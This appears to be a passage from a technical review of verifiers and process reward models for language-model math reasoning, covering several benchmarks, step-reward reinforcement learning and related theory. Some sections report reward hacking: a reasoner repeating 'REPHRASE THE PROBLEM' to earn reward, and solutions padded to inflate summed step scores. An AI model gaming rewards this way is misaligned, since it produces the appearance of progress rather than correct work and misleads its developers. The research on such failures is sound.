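| The likeliest step, given no rationale | A random step | The benefit of preferring likely text |
| The likeliest step, given RATIONALYST's rationale | The likeliest step, given no rationale | The benefit of the rationale |
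| Rationales from RATIONALYST | Rationales from the original Llama | The benefit of training on rationales |
| Rationales from RATIONALYST | Rationales from GPT-4 | Special training against a larger model |
| RATIONALYST | A PRM trained on the same questions | Rationales against step labels |
| RATIONALYST | Majority voting at equal cost | Guidance against more samples |

*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) applies this principle to predicting dementia from health records. The researchers trained models on the same records and changed only the text the models learned to produce: a bare label, a free-form rationale followed by the label, or a stepwise rationale followed by the label. They varied one setting at a time and used paired tests to assess the differences.

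The experiment would also need more test problems than GSM8K provides. With unpaired scores, a 1.6-point lead would need about 4,700 problems to reach the usual 95 percent threshold, close to the size of the MATH test set. Comparing scores question by question would reduce that number, as would averaging several answers to each question. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, averaging four answers per question halves the variance of a score.

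Final answers alone would still be too narrow a measure. RATIONALYST was meant to supply reasoning that text leaves unstated, but none of the tests measured how many steps were omitted or whether right answers rested on sound steps. Annotators could compare the chains written with and without guidance, looking for missing inferences as well as errors. They could also give every verifier the same partial solution and the same three next steps, then compare their choices. In the full tests, two systems work on different chains once they choose different steps, so their later choices can't be compared directly.

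### Stated limits and later use

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments were not comprehensive. They planned to add tasks, compare RATIONALYST with other outcome and process verifiers, and vary the mixture of rationales. They lacked the computing power to extract rationales with a stronger model such as Llama-3-70B or to use OpenWebMath, the text used to train Quiet-STaR. They also expected RATIONALYST to work with more elaborate searches that keep several partial solutions at once.

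Jiang and colleagues published the paper at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The abstract still included the 3.9-point gain and both comparisons. They also released the code, data and model, so other researchers could run most of the missing comparisons. No one appears to have independently replicated the results, and no later paper seems to have used RATIONALYST as a baseline.

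## Can verifiers find the wrong step? Tests from late 2024 to 2026

RATIONALYST's developers, like most researchers before them, judged verifiers by how many final answers were correct. From late 2024, researchers increasingly tested verifiers directly by having them identify the first wrong step in a finished solution.

Best-of-N accuracy depends on the reasoner as well as the verifier, as Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *ProcessBench*. If all eight candidate solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, the verifier's choice doesn't affect accuracy. A verifier also gets credit for choosing a right answer reached by faulty reasoning.

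*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared seven PRMs on both kinds of test. Math-Shepherd's PRM was the worst at judging steps, scoring 47.0 against 65.5 for a Qwen PRM of the same size. But when choosing among eight solutions, it picked a correct one 74.3 percent of the time, compared with 73.4 percent for the Qwen PRM. Across all seven PRMs, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.05, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. The seven PRMs' results at choosing solutions were within 2.4 points of each other, so chance probably explains part of the mismatch, but results that close also can't show which PRMs judge steps well.

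### ProcessBench

Each of the 3,400 cases in ProcessBench is a mathematics problem with a solution written by one of 12 open models. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The verifier has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none.

Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the errors, using a reference solution. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more read it if they disagreed. The team kept a solution only if three experts gave the same verdict, and discarded about 30 percent of the solutions. Requiring agreement makes the labels more reliable, but it may have removed some of the hardest cases.

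The team picked equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Among those with right answers, 3.5 percent contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8 percent on MATH, 32.2 percent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH. The models that wrote the solutions date from 2024, so these rates don't describe current models. The trend still matters because Uesato and colleagues had explained the success of outcome labels by saying that bad steps rarely lead to right answers, which is true of grade-school problems but not of olympiad problems.

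ProcessBench combines two accuracies into one score. Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier names exactly the right step, and b the share of sound solutions that it accepts. The F1 score is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

On GSM8K, for example, a prompted Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct accepted every error-free solution but located only 15.5 percent of the errors. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of those two rates, is 2 × 100 × 15.5 / 115.5 = 26.8, compared with an ordinary average of 57.8. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so a verifier that accepts everything scores zero.

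The table compares PRMs with general models simply prompted to criticise the solution. QwQ-32B-Preview and o1-mini are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering.

| Verifier | Kind | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | PRM | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork, 7B | PRM | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Trained on PRM800K, 7B | PRM | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
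| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | prompted | 76.2 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | prompted | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | prompted | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | prompted | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The five public PRMs in the test had average F1 scores between 26.6 and 42.1, well below the best prompted models. Their scores also fell faster as the problems got harder. On OlympiadBench, the Skywork PRM located 17.9 percent of the errors and accepted only 31.9 percent of the sound solutions. Choosing the best possible cutoff between good and bad step scores for that set raised its F1 score only from 22.9 to 27.1, so the cutoff was not the main problem.

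Zheng and colleagues blame Monte Carlo labelling, which is less reliable on hard problems. The PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels performed much better, but it also started from a stronger mathematics model than the Math-Shepherd PRM.

The prompted models also had the advantage of more computation. The open ones voted over eight critiques of each solution, while a PRM reads the solution once. When QwQ writes a single critique and always chooses the most likely token, its average falls from 71.5 to 49.1, below that of the PRM trained on PRM800K. Part of that drop may come from the change in token selection rather than the loss of voting.

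### Better PRMs in 2025 and 2026

The Qwen team's next PRMs, from January 2025, closed much of the gap. The 7-billion-parameter version, trained on the filtered labels described earlier, scored 73.5. A 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3, which Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Hard2Verify* as the state of the art on ProcessBench.

Later PRMs have not clearly overtaken Qwen's PRM. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) compared it with a new training method. The new method did better on the MATH problems, by 4.2 percent, but Qwen's PRM was still the strongest overall, which the paper attributes to Qwen's much larger set of step labels. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels, which stand in for real step labels, did very badly.

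The 78.3 is the best score for a PRM, but OpenAI's o1-mini, which is not a PRM, had already scored 87.9 in December 2024. It was a small model even then, and reasoning models have improved a great deal since, so ProcessBench probably no longer distinguishes between the best of them.

### PRMBench and the errors that verifiers miss

ProcessBench shows whether a verifier finds an error but not which kinds it misses. PRMBench, which has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels, sorts errors by kind. To build it, Song and colleagues took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to include a particular kind of mistake. Volunteers checked a tenth of the results and found more than 92 percent of the changes valid.

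The score combines a verifier's F1 on sound steps with its F1 on faulty ones, and random guessing scores 50. The examples in the table are invented and use the clip problem. Gemini 2.0 Thinking, a prompted reasoning model, had the highest overall score of the models tested on the full set.

| Kind of case | Example | Qwen PRM, 72B | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | "She sells 24 more clips in April than in May." | 50.4 | 68.5 | 80.2 |
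| Circular reasoning | "The total is 72, so May is 24, so the total is 72." | 58.8 | 63.8 | 81.7 |
| False statement | "48 ÷ 2 = 26." | 73.7 | 72.9 | 84.8 |
| Conflict between steps | "May's 30 clips", after a line that gives 24 | 71.1 | 71.3 | 85.0 |
| Rule from the wrong field | "The months are independent, so multiply 48 by 24." | 72.2 | 71.0 | 81.3 |
| Confident falsehood | "Clearly, 48 + 24 = 62." | 78.6 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
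| Missing condition | "Altogether she sells 72", with May left out | 60.3 | 60.3 | 81.6 |
| Subtly altered claim | "May's sales are half of the total." | 71.2 | 65.7 | 82.1 |
| Correct alternative solution | "48 × 1.5 = 72." | 99.4 | 99.8 | 96.2 |
| Overall | | 68.2 | 68.8 | 83.8 |

The last kind of case contains no errors, so a verifier that approves everything does well on it. Some PRMs approve almost everything. ReasonEval-7B, for example, accepted 95.5 percent of sound steps but caught only 21.2 percent of faulty ones.

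Song and colleagues conclude that even the best open PRMs lag behind leading general models. However, the largest Qwen PRM's overall score is only 0.6 points below Gemini's and is higher than GPT-4o's 66.8. The PRM is at least as good as Gemini at catching false statements, but no better than chance at noticing redundant steps.

That weakness partly reflects how developers define a correct step. They usually train PRMs to recognise true steps, not useful ones, so a PRM that accepts a redundant but true step, such as "She sells 24 more clips in April than in May", is doing what it was trained to do. When ProcessBench trained its PRM on PRM800K, it counted OpenAI's "neutral" steps as correct, including steps that were valid but unhelpful.

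Missing conditions are a more serious weakness because they leave the argument incomplete. Both verifiers in the table scored 60.3, about 21 points below people. The highest-scoring model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 63.3 on a sample of the cases. These results fit the difficulty with omitted steps described earlier.

The mistakes GPT-4o inserted may be easier or harder to spot than those models make naturally. PRMBench is therefore better for comparing a verifier's strengths and weaknesses than for estimating how many errors it would catch in practice.

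### Hard2Verify and olympiad proofs

About 90% of ProcessBench's problems have a short final answer, and a verifier may have seen that answer in training. Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify mostly from problems that call for a proof or another open-ended response. They took 80 problems from recent olympiads and collected 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in these solutions.

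A step failed if it contained a mistake, depended on an earlier one, or used a result without stating and justifying it properly. By this strict standard, 58 percent of the steps were correct, but fully correct proofs were much rarer. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions had no faulty step.

Scores for finding the first error fell sharply compared with ProcessBench:

| Verifier | Kind | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
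|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | prompted | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | prompted | 58.0 | 2.5 |

The prompted models had eight votes on ProcessBench and only one critique on Hard2Verify, which explains some of their drop but not the PRMs' drop. Newer reasoning models did much better. GPT-5 scored 69.7, the open model gpt-oss-120B scored 60.6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5.

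The Qwen PRMs are poor at finding the first wrong step, but they are not worse than chance. Pandit and colleagues describe them as far worse than random guessing, but their figure of 50 for guessing applies to a yes-or-no verdict, not to picking out the first wrong step in a proof of about nine steps.

Weak verifiers failed mainly by approving nearly everything. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that a statement held in general but proved it for only one input. The human graders rejected the step, while a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance accepted it without mentioning the gap. The same model also accepted a proof by cases that left out one of the cases. PRMBench had found this kind of omission hard to detect.

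The scores also depended on the prompt. When the models judged every step and the first step they rejected was taken as their answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7. The ByteDance model's score fell from 45.2 to 33.6, so a ranking based on a single prompt can mislead.

Pandit and colleagues also report that checking was easier than solving. For each problem, they compared the share of steps a model wrote correctly with the share of its own steps it later judged accurately, and the second was usually higher. But a model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, because it would be right about only the correct steps. The result therefore shows only that the models did better than they would have by approving every step.

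### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

Unlike a conventional PRM, which only outputs a score, a generative verifier can redo a calculation or test a claim before deciding. Prompted general models already do this, but often unreliably. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier called ThinkPRM to do it better, using very few step labels.

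They made the training data as follows:

1. They took problems and partial or complete solutions from PRM800K, which come with human step labels.
2. They had QwQ-32B-Preview write a critique of each solution, ending every step's check with "correct" or "incorrect".
3. They kept a critique only if its verdict on every step matched the human label, its format was usable and it was no longer than 4,096 tokens.
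4. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, about half of them for correct solutions, and fine-tuned several reasoning models on these.

Suppose QwQ checks the chain 48, 96, 144 from the clip problem. If it approves the first line and rejects the second because half of 48 is 24, its verdicts match the human labels and the critique is kept. If it approves "48 × 2 = 96" and rejects only the total, the critique is discarded, even though QwQ correctly concluded that the solution is wrong.

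The 1,000 critiques contain 8,099 step verdicts, about 1 percent of the 712,000 labels in the PRM800K training set. The researchers consulted more labels than that, because they also needed labels to reject critiques. The 1 percent figure doesn't count what ThinkPRM gained from other models. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the critiques, and the models the researchers fine-tuned could already reason at length.

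The step-by-step filter was important. In another experiment, the researchers kept any critique whose last verdict agreed with the final answer, whatever its verdicts on the other steps. That gave them 128,000 critiques instead of 65,000, but the resulting verifier was clearly worse at guiding a search for solutions.

The next table shows how the fine-tuning affected scores on two olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench. These scores measure yes-or-no verdicts on whole solutions, so they can't be compared with the first-error scores above. Random guessing scores 39.1 on OlympiadBench and 32.7 on Omni-MATH.

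| Starting model | OlympiadBench, prompted | OlympiadBench, ThinkPRM | Omni-MATH, prompted | Omni-MATH, ThinkPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 5.0 | 76.3 | 5.4 | 75.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 44.8 | 73.4 | 45.7 | 74.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 14B | 72.8 | 87.3 | 67.8 | 85.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 73.1 | 55.5 | 73.2 |

Part of the improvement came from the models learning to reach a verdict. Before training, more than half of the smallest model's critiques contained no usable verdict, because it repeated itself or started solving the problem. After training, fewer than 2 percent did. Better instructions could also have produced some of the gain. When Khalifa and colleagues told the untrained 14-billion-parameter model to look for the first wrong step before giving its verdict, it scored 77.7 and 76.6. ThinkPRM leads that version by 9 or 10 points, compared with 15 to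 18 in the table.

On ProcessBench, ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher than conventional PRMs trained from the same starting models on all of PRM800K. The 1.5-billion-parameter version led by about 5 points when the verifiers guided a search on MATH problems. ThinkPRM was also ahead by 8 percent on physics questions and 4.5 percent on programming problems, although both kinds of verifier had trained only on mathematics. The tests outside ProcessBench were small, with 100 mathematics problems, 86 physics questions and 200 programming problems, so the lead in physics amounts to about seven questions. ThinkPRM's lead across all these tests is more persuasive than any single margin.

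Khalifa and colleagues published the work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. GenPRM, another generative verifier from 2025, also writes and runs code as part of its checks.

Generative verifiers' scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to rank several plausible solutions. Once ThinkPRM, one such verifier, has labeled a step wrong, it is more likely to reject later steps. Its critiques are usually 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long, often longer than the solution.

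Longer critiques seem to help. On Hard2Verify, raising gpt-oss-20B's reasoning effort from low to high lifted its F1 score for judging steps from 59.7 to 70.9, while taking a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort critiques brought almost no improvement. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a proof is sequential work, so one long critique is better than many short ones. For ThinkPRM, however, Khalifa and colleagues found that with equal numbers of tokens, averaging separate critiques did about as well as making the verifier recheck its work, and sometimes slightly better.

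### Is it better to verify or to sample more solutions?

Researchers usually compare verifiers with majority voting on the same number of solutions, which ignores the computation used for verification. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared them at the same total computation, using generative verifiers that judged whole solutions.

Suppose a model writes S solutions and V critiques of each one, and a critique is λ times as long as a solution. Measured in units of one solution, the cost is

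C = S(1 + λV).

The fine-tuned verifier had λ = 2, meaning each critique takes two units of compute and each solution takes one. A budget of 256 units therefore covers 256 solutions with majority voting, 85 solutions with one critique each (3 units per solution), or only three solutions with 32 critiques each (65 units per solution).

The verifier matched voting with a quarter as many solutions, so it looked efficient by that measure. But when both methods used the same amount of computation, voting did better until that amount became large. The table shows how much computation the verifier needed relative to voting.

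| Model and test | Computation to match voting | Best gain over voting | Computation for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned verifier, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned verifier, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted verifier, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, prompted verifier, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |
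| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned verifier, AIME 2024 | 16 times | nearly double | 256 times |

The MATH tests used only 128 problems, so a gain of 3.8 percent is at most about five problems. The large gain came on AIME, a difficult high-school competition where Llama usually fails. This matches OpenAI's 2023 results on exam questions, where verifiers improved on voting most for the hardest problems.

Voting also stops improving after about 128 solutions, so a small budget is better used on generating more solutions, while a developer already past that point gains more from verification. Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grew with C^0.57 and the best number of critiques per solution with C^0.39, where C is the compute budget. With ten times the budget, that means about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many critiques of each. Their fine-tuned verifier needed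 up to 16 times less computation than a prompted one to reach the same accuracy.

These figures don't apply directly to conventional PRMs, which use much less compute. Reading a token takes roughly as many operations as writing one, so a PRM the same size as the reasoner only about doubles the compute per solution. A fair comparison is therefore with majority voting over twice as many solutions.

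Newer work still tends to omit this comparison. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier to check a solution forwards from the premises and backwards from the answer, running Python code where that helps. Choosing among 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, it picked a correct one 79.0 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for a prompted Qwen3-4B (the model it was trained from), 70.2 percent for Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM and 55.4 percent for a 70-billion-parameter ORM. Every verifier had the same number of solutions, but the new one uses far more computation on each, and the main comparison does not include majority voting. The result therefore shows that training improved the verifier, but not that its checks justify the extra computation.

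### When a small trained verifier beats a larger model

The verifiers in these tests often differ in size, training and reasoning length all at once, but a few comparisons change mainly one of these. Scores are F1 for finding the first error, except in the last row, where the verifier judges every step.

| What changes | What stays the same | Test | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human step labels | Starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | ProcessBench | 19.9 to 56.5 |
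| Size, from 7B to 72B | Prompted Qwen2.5-Instruct models | ProcessBench | 32.6 to 61.2 |
| Size, from 7B to 72B | Qwen's PRMs of 2025 | ProcessBench | 73.5 to 78.3 |
| Training to reason at length | Prompted 32B Qwen models, eight votes | ProcessBench | 49.3 to 71.5 |
| Reasoning effort, from low to high | Prompted gpt-oss-120B | Hard2Verify | 61.5 to 74.6 |

Training a small model on step labels improved it more than a tenfold increase in size improved a model without that training. Extra size added much less once a model had been trained on good step labels. As a result, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, about 12 points above both Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o. The labels have to be good, however, since Math-Shepherd's PRM is the same size and scored 31.5.

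The advantage disappears against models that reason at length. o1-mini scored 14 points higher than the same PRM, although OpenAI has not described training it as a verifier. The effect of reasoning is harder to measure than the table suggests, because the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's lead over its ordinary counterpart shrinks from 22 points to 4 when each model produces a single critique. ThinkPRM and the verifier in *AgentV-RL* both started from reasoning models and improved further with training, which suggests that a small model gains most from combining reasoning with verifier training.

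RATIONALYST's near-tie with GPT-4 fits this pattern, because GPT-4 reasoned only briefly, on problems similar to RATIONALYST's training questions.

On the harder problems in Hard2Verify, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM still scored twice as high as the prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, but it found few of the errors. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model of similar size with no verifier training, scored slightly higher than the PRM, at 34.3. The prompted verifiers ranked roughly in order of how well they could solve such problems themselves. Pandit and colleagues take this to suggest that a verifier needs a certain level of mathematical ability to check a proof, and the PRMs' results suggest that step labels from easier problems don't provide it.

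## Step rewards in reinforcement learning, 2024 to 2026

Training a reasoning model on scores from a verifier that misses many errors encourages reward hacking. But researchers kept trying to train on step scores because rewards for final answers also have a weakness.

### Credit assignment

Suppose a reasoner writes four solutions to the version of the clip problem with a price of 3 dollars, and only one reaches the right answer, 216 dollars. An answer check gives that solution a reward of 1 and the others 0. A common training rule subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each reward, so the right solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The algorithm applies each solution's result to every token in it. If a wrong solution works out May's sales correctly and makes its only mistake at "48 + 24 = 62", training makes both the correct line and the faulty one less likely.

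An outcome reward does not identify which steps in a chain were correct, a credit assignment problem that Lightman and colleagues had described. Training on outcome rewards eventually solves it, because correct steps appear more often in right solutions than in wrong ones, so over many samples they are rewarded more than they are penalized. But a long chain has many steps and only one reward, so the model may need a great many samples.

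Step rewards should speed this up, but the early gains were small. Math-Shepherd's step rewards had beaten outcome rewards by about two points. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) put the usual gain from automatically labelled step rewards at 1 to 2 percent and argued that earlier researchers had rewarded the wrong quantity.

### Rewarding progress

Math-Shepherd scored a step by the chance of success after it, which depends heavily on how good the earlier steps were. Setlur and colleagues instead reward the change that the step brings:

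progress(h) = Q(h) − Q(h − 1),

where Q(h) is the chance of reaching the right answer from the text up to and including step h, and Q(0) is the chance from the question alone. The table applies this to the faulty solution used earlier to explain Monte Carlo labels, with an invented starting chance of 0.75.

| Text so far | Chance of success | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.75 | |
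| 1. In April she sells 48 clips. | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2. In May she sells 48 ÷ 2 = 24 clips. | 0.875 | +0.125 |
| 3. Altogether she sells 48 + 24 = 62 clips. | 0 | −0.875 |
| 4. She takes 62 × 3 = 186 dollars. | 0 | 0 |

The whole penalty falls on step 3, where the error is. Step 4 does no further harm, so it gets no penalty.

The distinction also affects which partial solutions a search keeps. In one of the paper's examples, the search ranks partial solutions by their chance of success. It keeps a step that lowers that chance by 0.05 and drops one that raises it by 0.20, only because the harmful step started from a more promising position.

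The chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues call this model the prover and argue that it should be a different model from the reasoner. A standard algorithm already estimates the reasoner's own progress from outcome rewards, so adding the same quantity would not change the direction of training. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it can recover from almost any step, so its chance of success is nearly the same after a good step as after a bad one.

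One way to build a somewhat stronger prover is to give the reasoner K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the prover succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)^K.

Suppose the reasoner's chance of success is 0.10 after one possible step and 0.30 after another.

| Attempts, K | After the weaker step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
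| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Giving the prover four attempts doubles the gap between the steps, while giving it 32 almost removes the gap. In search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32.

"Rewarding Progress: Scaling Automated Process Verifiers for LLM Reasoning" (2024) trained a verifier to predict how much each reasoning step changes a separate "prover" model's chance of reaching the correct answer, and added a weighted version of that prediction to the outcome reward. On MATH, Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters ended up more than 7 percent more accurate than with outcome rewards alone (more than 6 percent in the abstract). They reached a given accuracy in about one-sixth as many training iterations, though this count leaves out the sampling needed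 to build the verifier.

The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both reasoners, although both reasoners surpassed it early in training. This fits the argument that a prover needs to distinguish between the reasoner's steps but doesn't need to solve more problems than the reasoner.

Step rewards also kept the reasoner's attempts more varied. With 64 or more attempts at each problem, the smaller model solved fewer problems after training on outcomes alone than it had after its initial fine-tuning. Progress rewards avoid some of this loss of variety because a useful step earns credit even if the solution later fails.

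### How a sum of step scores rewards extra steps

If the reward were the sum of each step's raw chance of success, a model could increase it by padding its solution. In the table above, the solution with the wrong answer would get 0.75 + 0.875 = 1.625, less than the 1.9 for a correct two-step solution with chances of 0.9 and 1.0. But repeating "In April she sells 48 clips" before the mistake would add another 0.75, raising the wrong solution's total to 2.375.

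Progress removes this incentive because the intermediate chances cancel:

sum of progress = Q(last step) − Q(0).

The faulty solution gets −0.75 and a correct one gets +0.25, however many lines they contain. Repeating a line adds no reward because it doesn't change the chance of success.

Setlur and colleagues saw a similar failure when they rewarded the prover's raw chance of success instead of its progress. In several training runs, the reasoner learned to open its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover can usually still solve the problem after this harmless step, so the step earned a good reward every time. The reasoner kept repeating it and didn't learn the better strategy of solving the problem. In one published example, it restates an expression correctly, substitutes the values and gives −2, but the correct answer is −12.

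### DeepSeek-R1 and the return to final answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far a model's reasoning could improve without step rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, with no worked solutions to imitate. R1-Zero received one reward for a correct final answer, or for code that passed test cases, and another for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers.

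The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a version of the rule in the four-solution example. For each question the model wrote 16 solutions, and solution i received the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training made solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and to 86.7 percent with majority voting. The chains also grew much longer, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches, although training did not directly reward either behavior.

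DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of several AI projects, lists three reasons from DeepSeek's report. A step is hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned process reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the PRM to prevent this complicates the whole system.

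The first two reasons match difficulties that other researchers measured. The third applies to learned rewards in general, and DeepSeek also avoided learned outcome rewards for reasoning tasks. It used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety when training the final model, R1, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement learning stage. Longer use risked reward hacking.

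R1's training also included a reward based on the reasoning chain itself. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese, so for R1 the developers rewarded the share of words in the chain that were in the intended language. This made the chains easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

R1 showed that rewarding only final answers is enough for a very large improvement. Cheng, Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B to test whether step rewards could add to it. They reported average scores on five tests of 48.3 percent with answer rewards, 49.3 with PRM rewards and 53.3 with both. However, the five PRM scores average 48.3, so neither reward alone was better than the other. Nearly all of the gain from combining them came from one test, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5 percent, so the result is promising but weak evidence for a general benefit.

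### Whether outcomes are harder to learn from in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from outcome labels is not much harder statistically than learning from step labels, even though an outcome label seems to contain much less information than a label on every step.

They consider a fixed collection of N solutions, each with H steps and a label giving only the total reward. An algorithm looks for a step-by-step reward function whose totals match these labels as closely as possible. The researchers then ask how wrong this function could be about a new reasoner that behaves differently from the one that produced the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the new reasoner's average total reward is at most a constant times

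H^(3/2) × √(C log(R/δ) / N),

where R is the number of reward functions under consideration and C measures coverage. To find C, take every situation and every step that could follow it, and divide how often the new reasoner takes that step there by how often the data contains it. C is the largest of these ratios.

Suppose a task has ten decisions with two options each, and earlier choices don't affect the situation at later decisions. The data contains each option half the time, while the new reasoner always picks the better one. Each good step is then twice as common in the new reasoner's solutions as in the data, so C = 2. The full sequence of ten good steps appears in only one in 1,024 of the collected solutions, so the same ratio for whole chains is 1,024. Jia and colleagues showed that coverage of single steps is enough for learning from outcomes, as it is for process supervision. Earlier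 analyses had suggested that learning from outcomes needed coverage of whole chains.

The proof is difficult because errors can cancel. A fitted reward function might assign too much reward to an early step and too little to a later one, and still give the right total. However, if many solutions reach the same state by different routes and then continue in different ways, the errors can't cancel in every combination of beginning and ending. A function that predicts the totals well must therefore be roughly right about the parts too.

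This argument is less useful for language models, because a model's state is all the text so far, and chains that begin differently never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for models working token by token, coverage of steps essentially becomes coverage of whole chains. In the example, C would rise from 2 to 1,024. Outcome and process supervision would still have similar guarantees, but both would be weak.

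The "polynomial factors" can also be large enough to matter in practice. Because the error bound grows with H^(3/2), keeping it constant requires data in proportion to H³, so a chain ten times longer could need 1,000 times as many solutions. This is an upper limit, not a measured requirement, and it grows far more slowly than one that doubles with every step.

The theorem also defines the outcome as the sum of the true step rewards, but the result of an answer check is not always such a sum. An answer check passes the chain 48, 26, 72 from the original clip problem, although two of its steps are wrong. If the errors always cancelled, no amount of such data would be enough to detect them. In addition, the theorem covers only data collected in advance, whereas a reasoner in reinforcement learning keeps producing new solutions as it changes.

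Jia and colleagues conclude that if process supervision works better than outcome supervision in practice, the cause is probably the training algorithms and not a lack of information in the outcomes. This conclusion is plausible when the only goal is right answers.

They also proved that rewarding progress under any prover leaves the best strategy unchanged, because the rewards add up to the outcome minus a constant. This guarantee does not hold when the reward is the sum of the raw chances of success. They constructed a task in which the strategy that maximises that sum falls short of the best one by at least a third of the maximum reward, even when every chance is known exactly.

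### Token rewards from outcome labels

PRIME (2025), short for *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, answers DeepSeek's objection about retraining. Its PRM is an ordinary language model that learns only from answer checks. The reward for token t is

r(t) = β log [p(token t | earlier text) / p₀(token t | earlier text)],

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β sets the scale. During training, the algorithm adds up these rewards over a whole solution and adjusts the model until the total predicts whether the final answer is right. If the trained model gives "72" a probability of 0.60 and the reference gives it 0.20, then with β = 0.05 the token's reward is 0.05 × log 3, or about 0.055.

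Developers can keep updating the process reward model (PRM) on the reasoner's latest solutions, because the answer checks used to reward the reasoner also provide labels for the PRM. These updates make it harder for the reasoner to exploit an outdated PRM, and they don't require a definition of a step.

The weakness is that the labels constrain only the total reward. Rewards of +2 and −1 for two halves of a solution fit the same label as −1 and +2. Solutions that share a beginning but end differently narrow down the possible rewards, although such overlaps are rare in long texts.

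*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* uses a similar ratio for software agents, which act over many steps in changing environments. Sampling many continuations from each step is impractical because some actions can't be undone and their results vary. The method measures progress by the log-ratio between a model trained with reinforcement learning and its reference model, so developers don't have to train a separate PRM.

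### Conditional reward modelling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, object that the log-ratio doesn't explain how a particular step affects the final answer. Their alternative, conditional reward modelling, starts from the point at which a solution goes irrecoverably wrong. Let h(t) be the probability that this happens at step t, given that it hasn't happened before. The probability that the whole solution of T steps is right is then

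S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)),

and the reward for step t is

r(t) = log(1 − h(t)).

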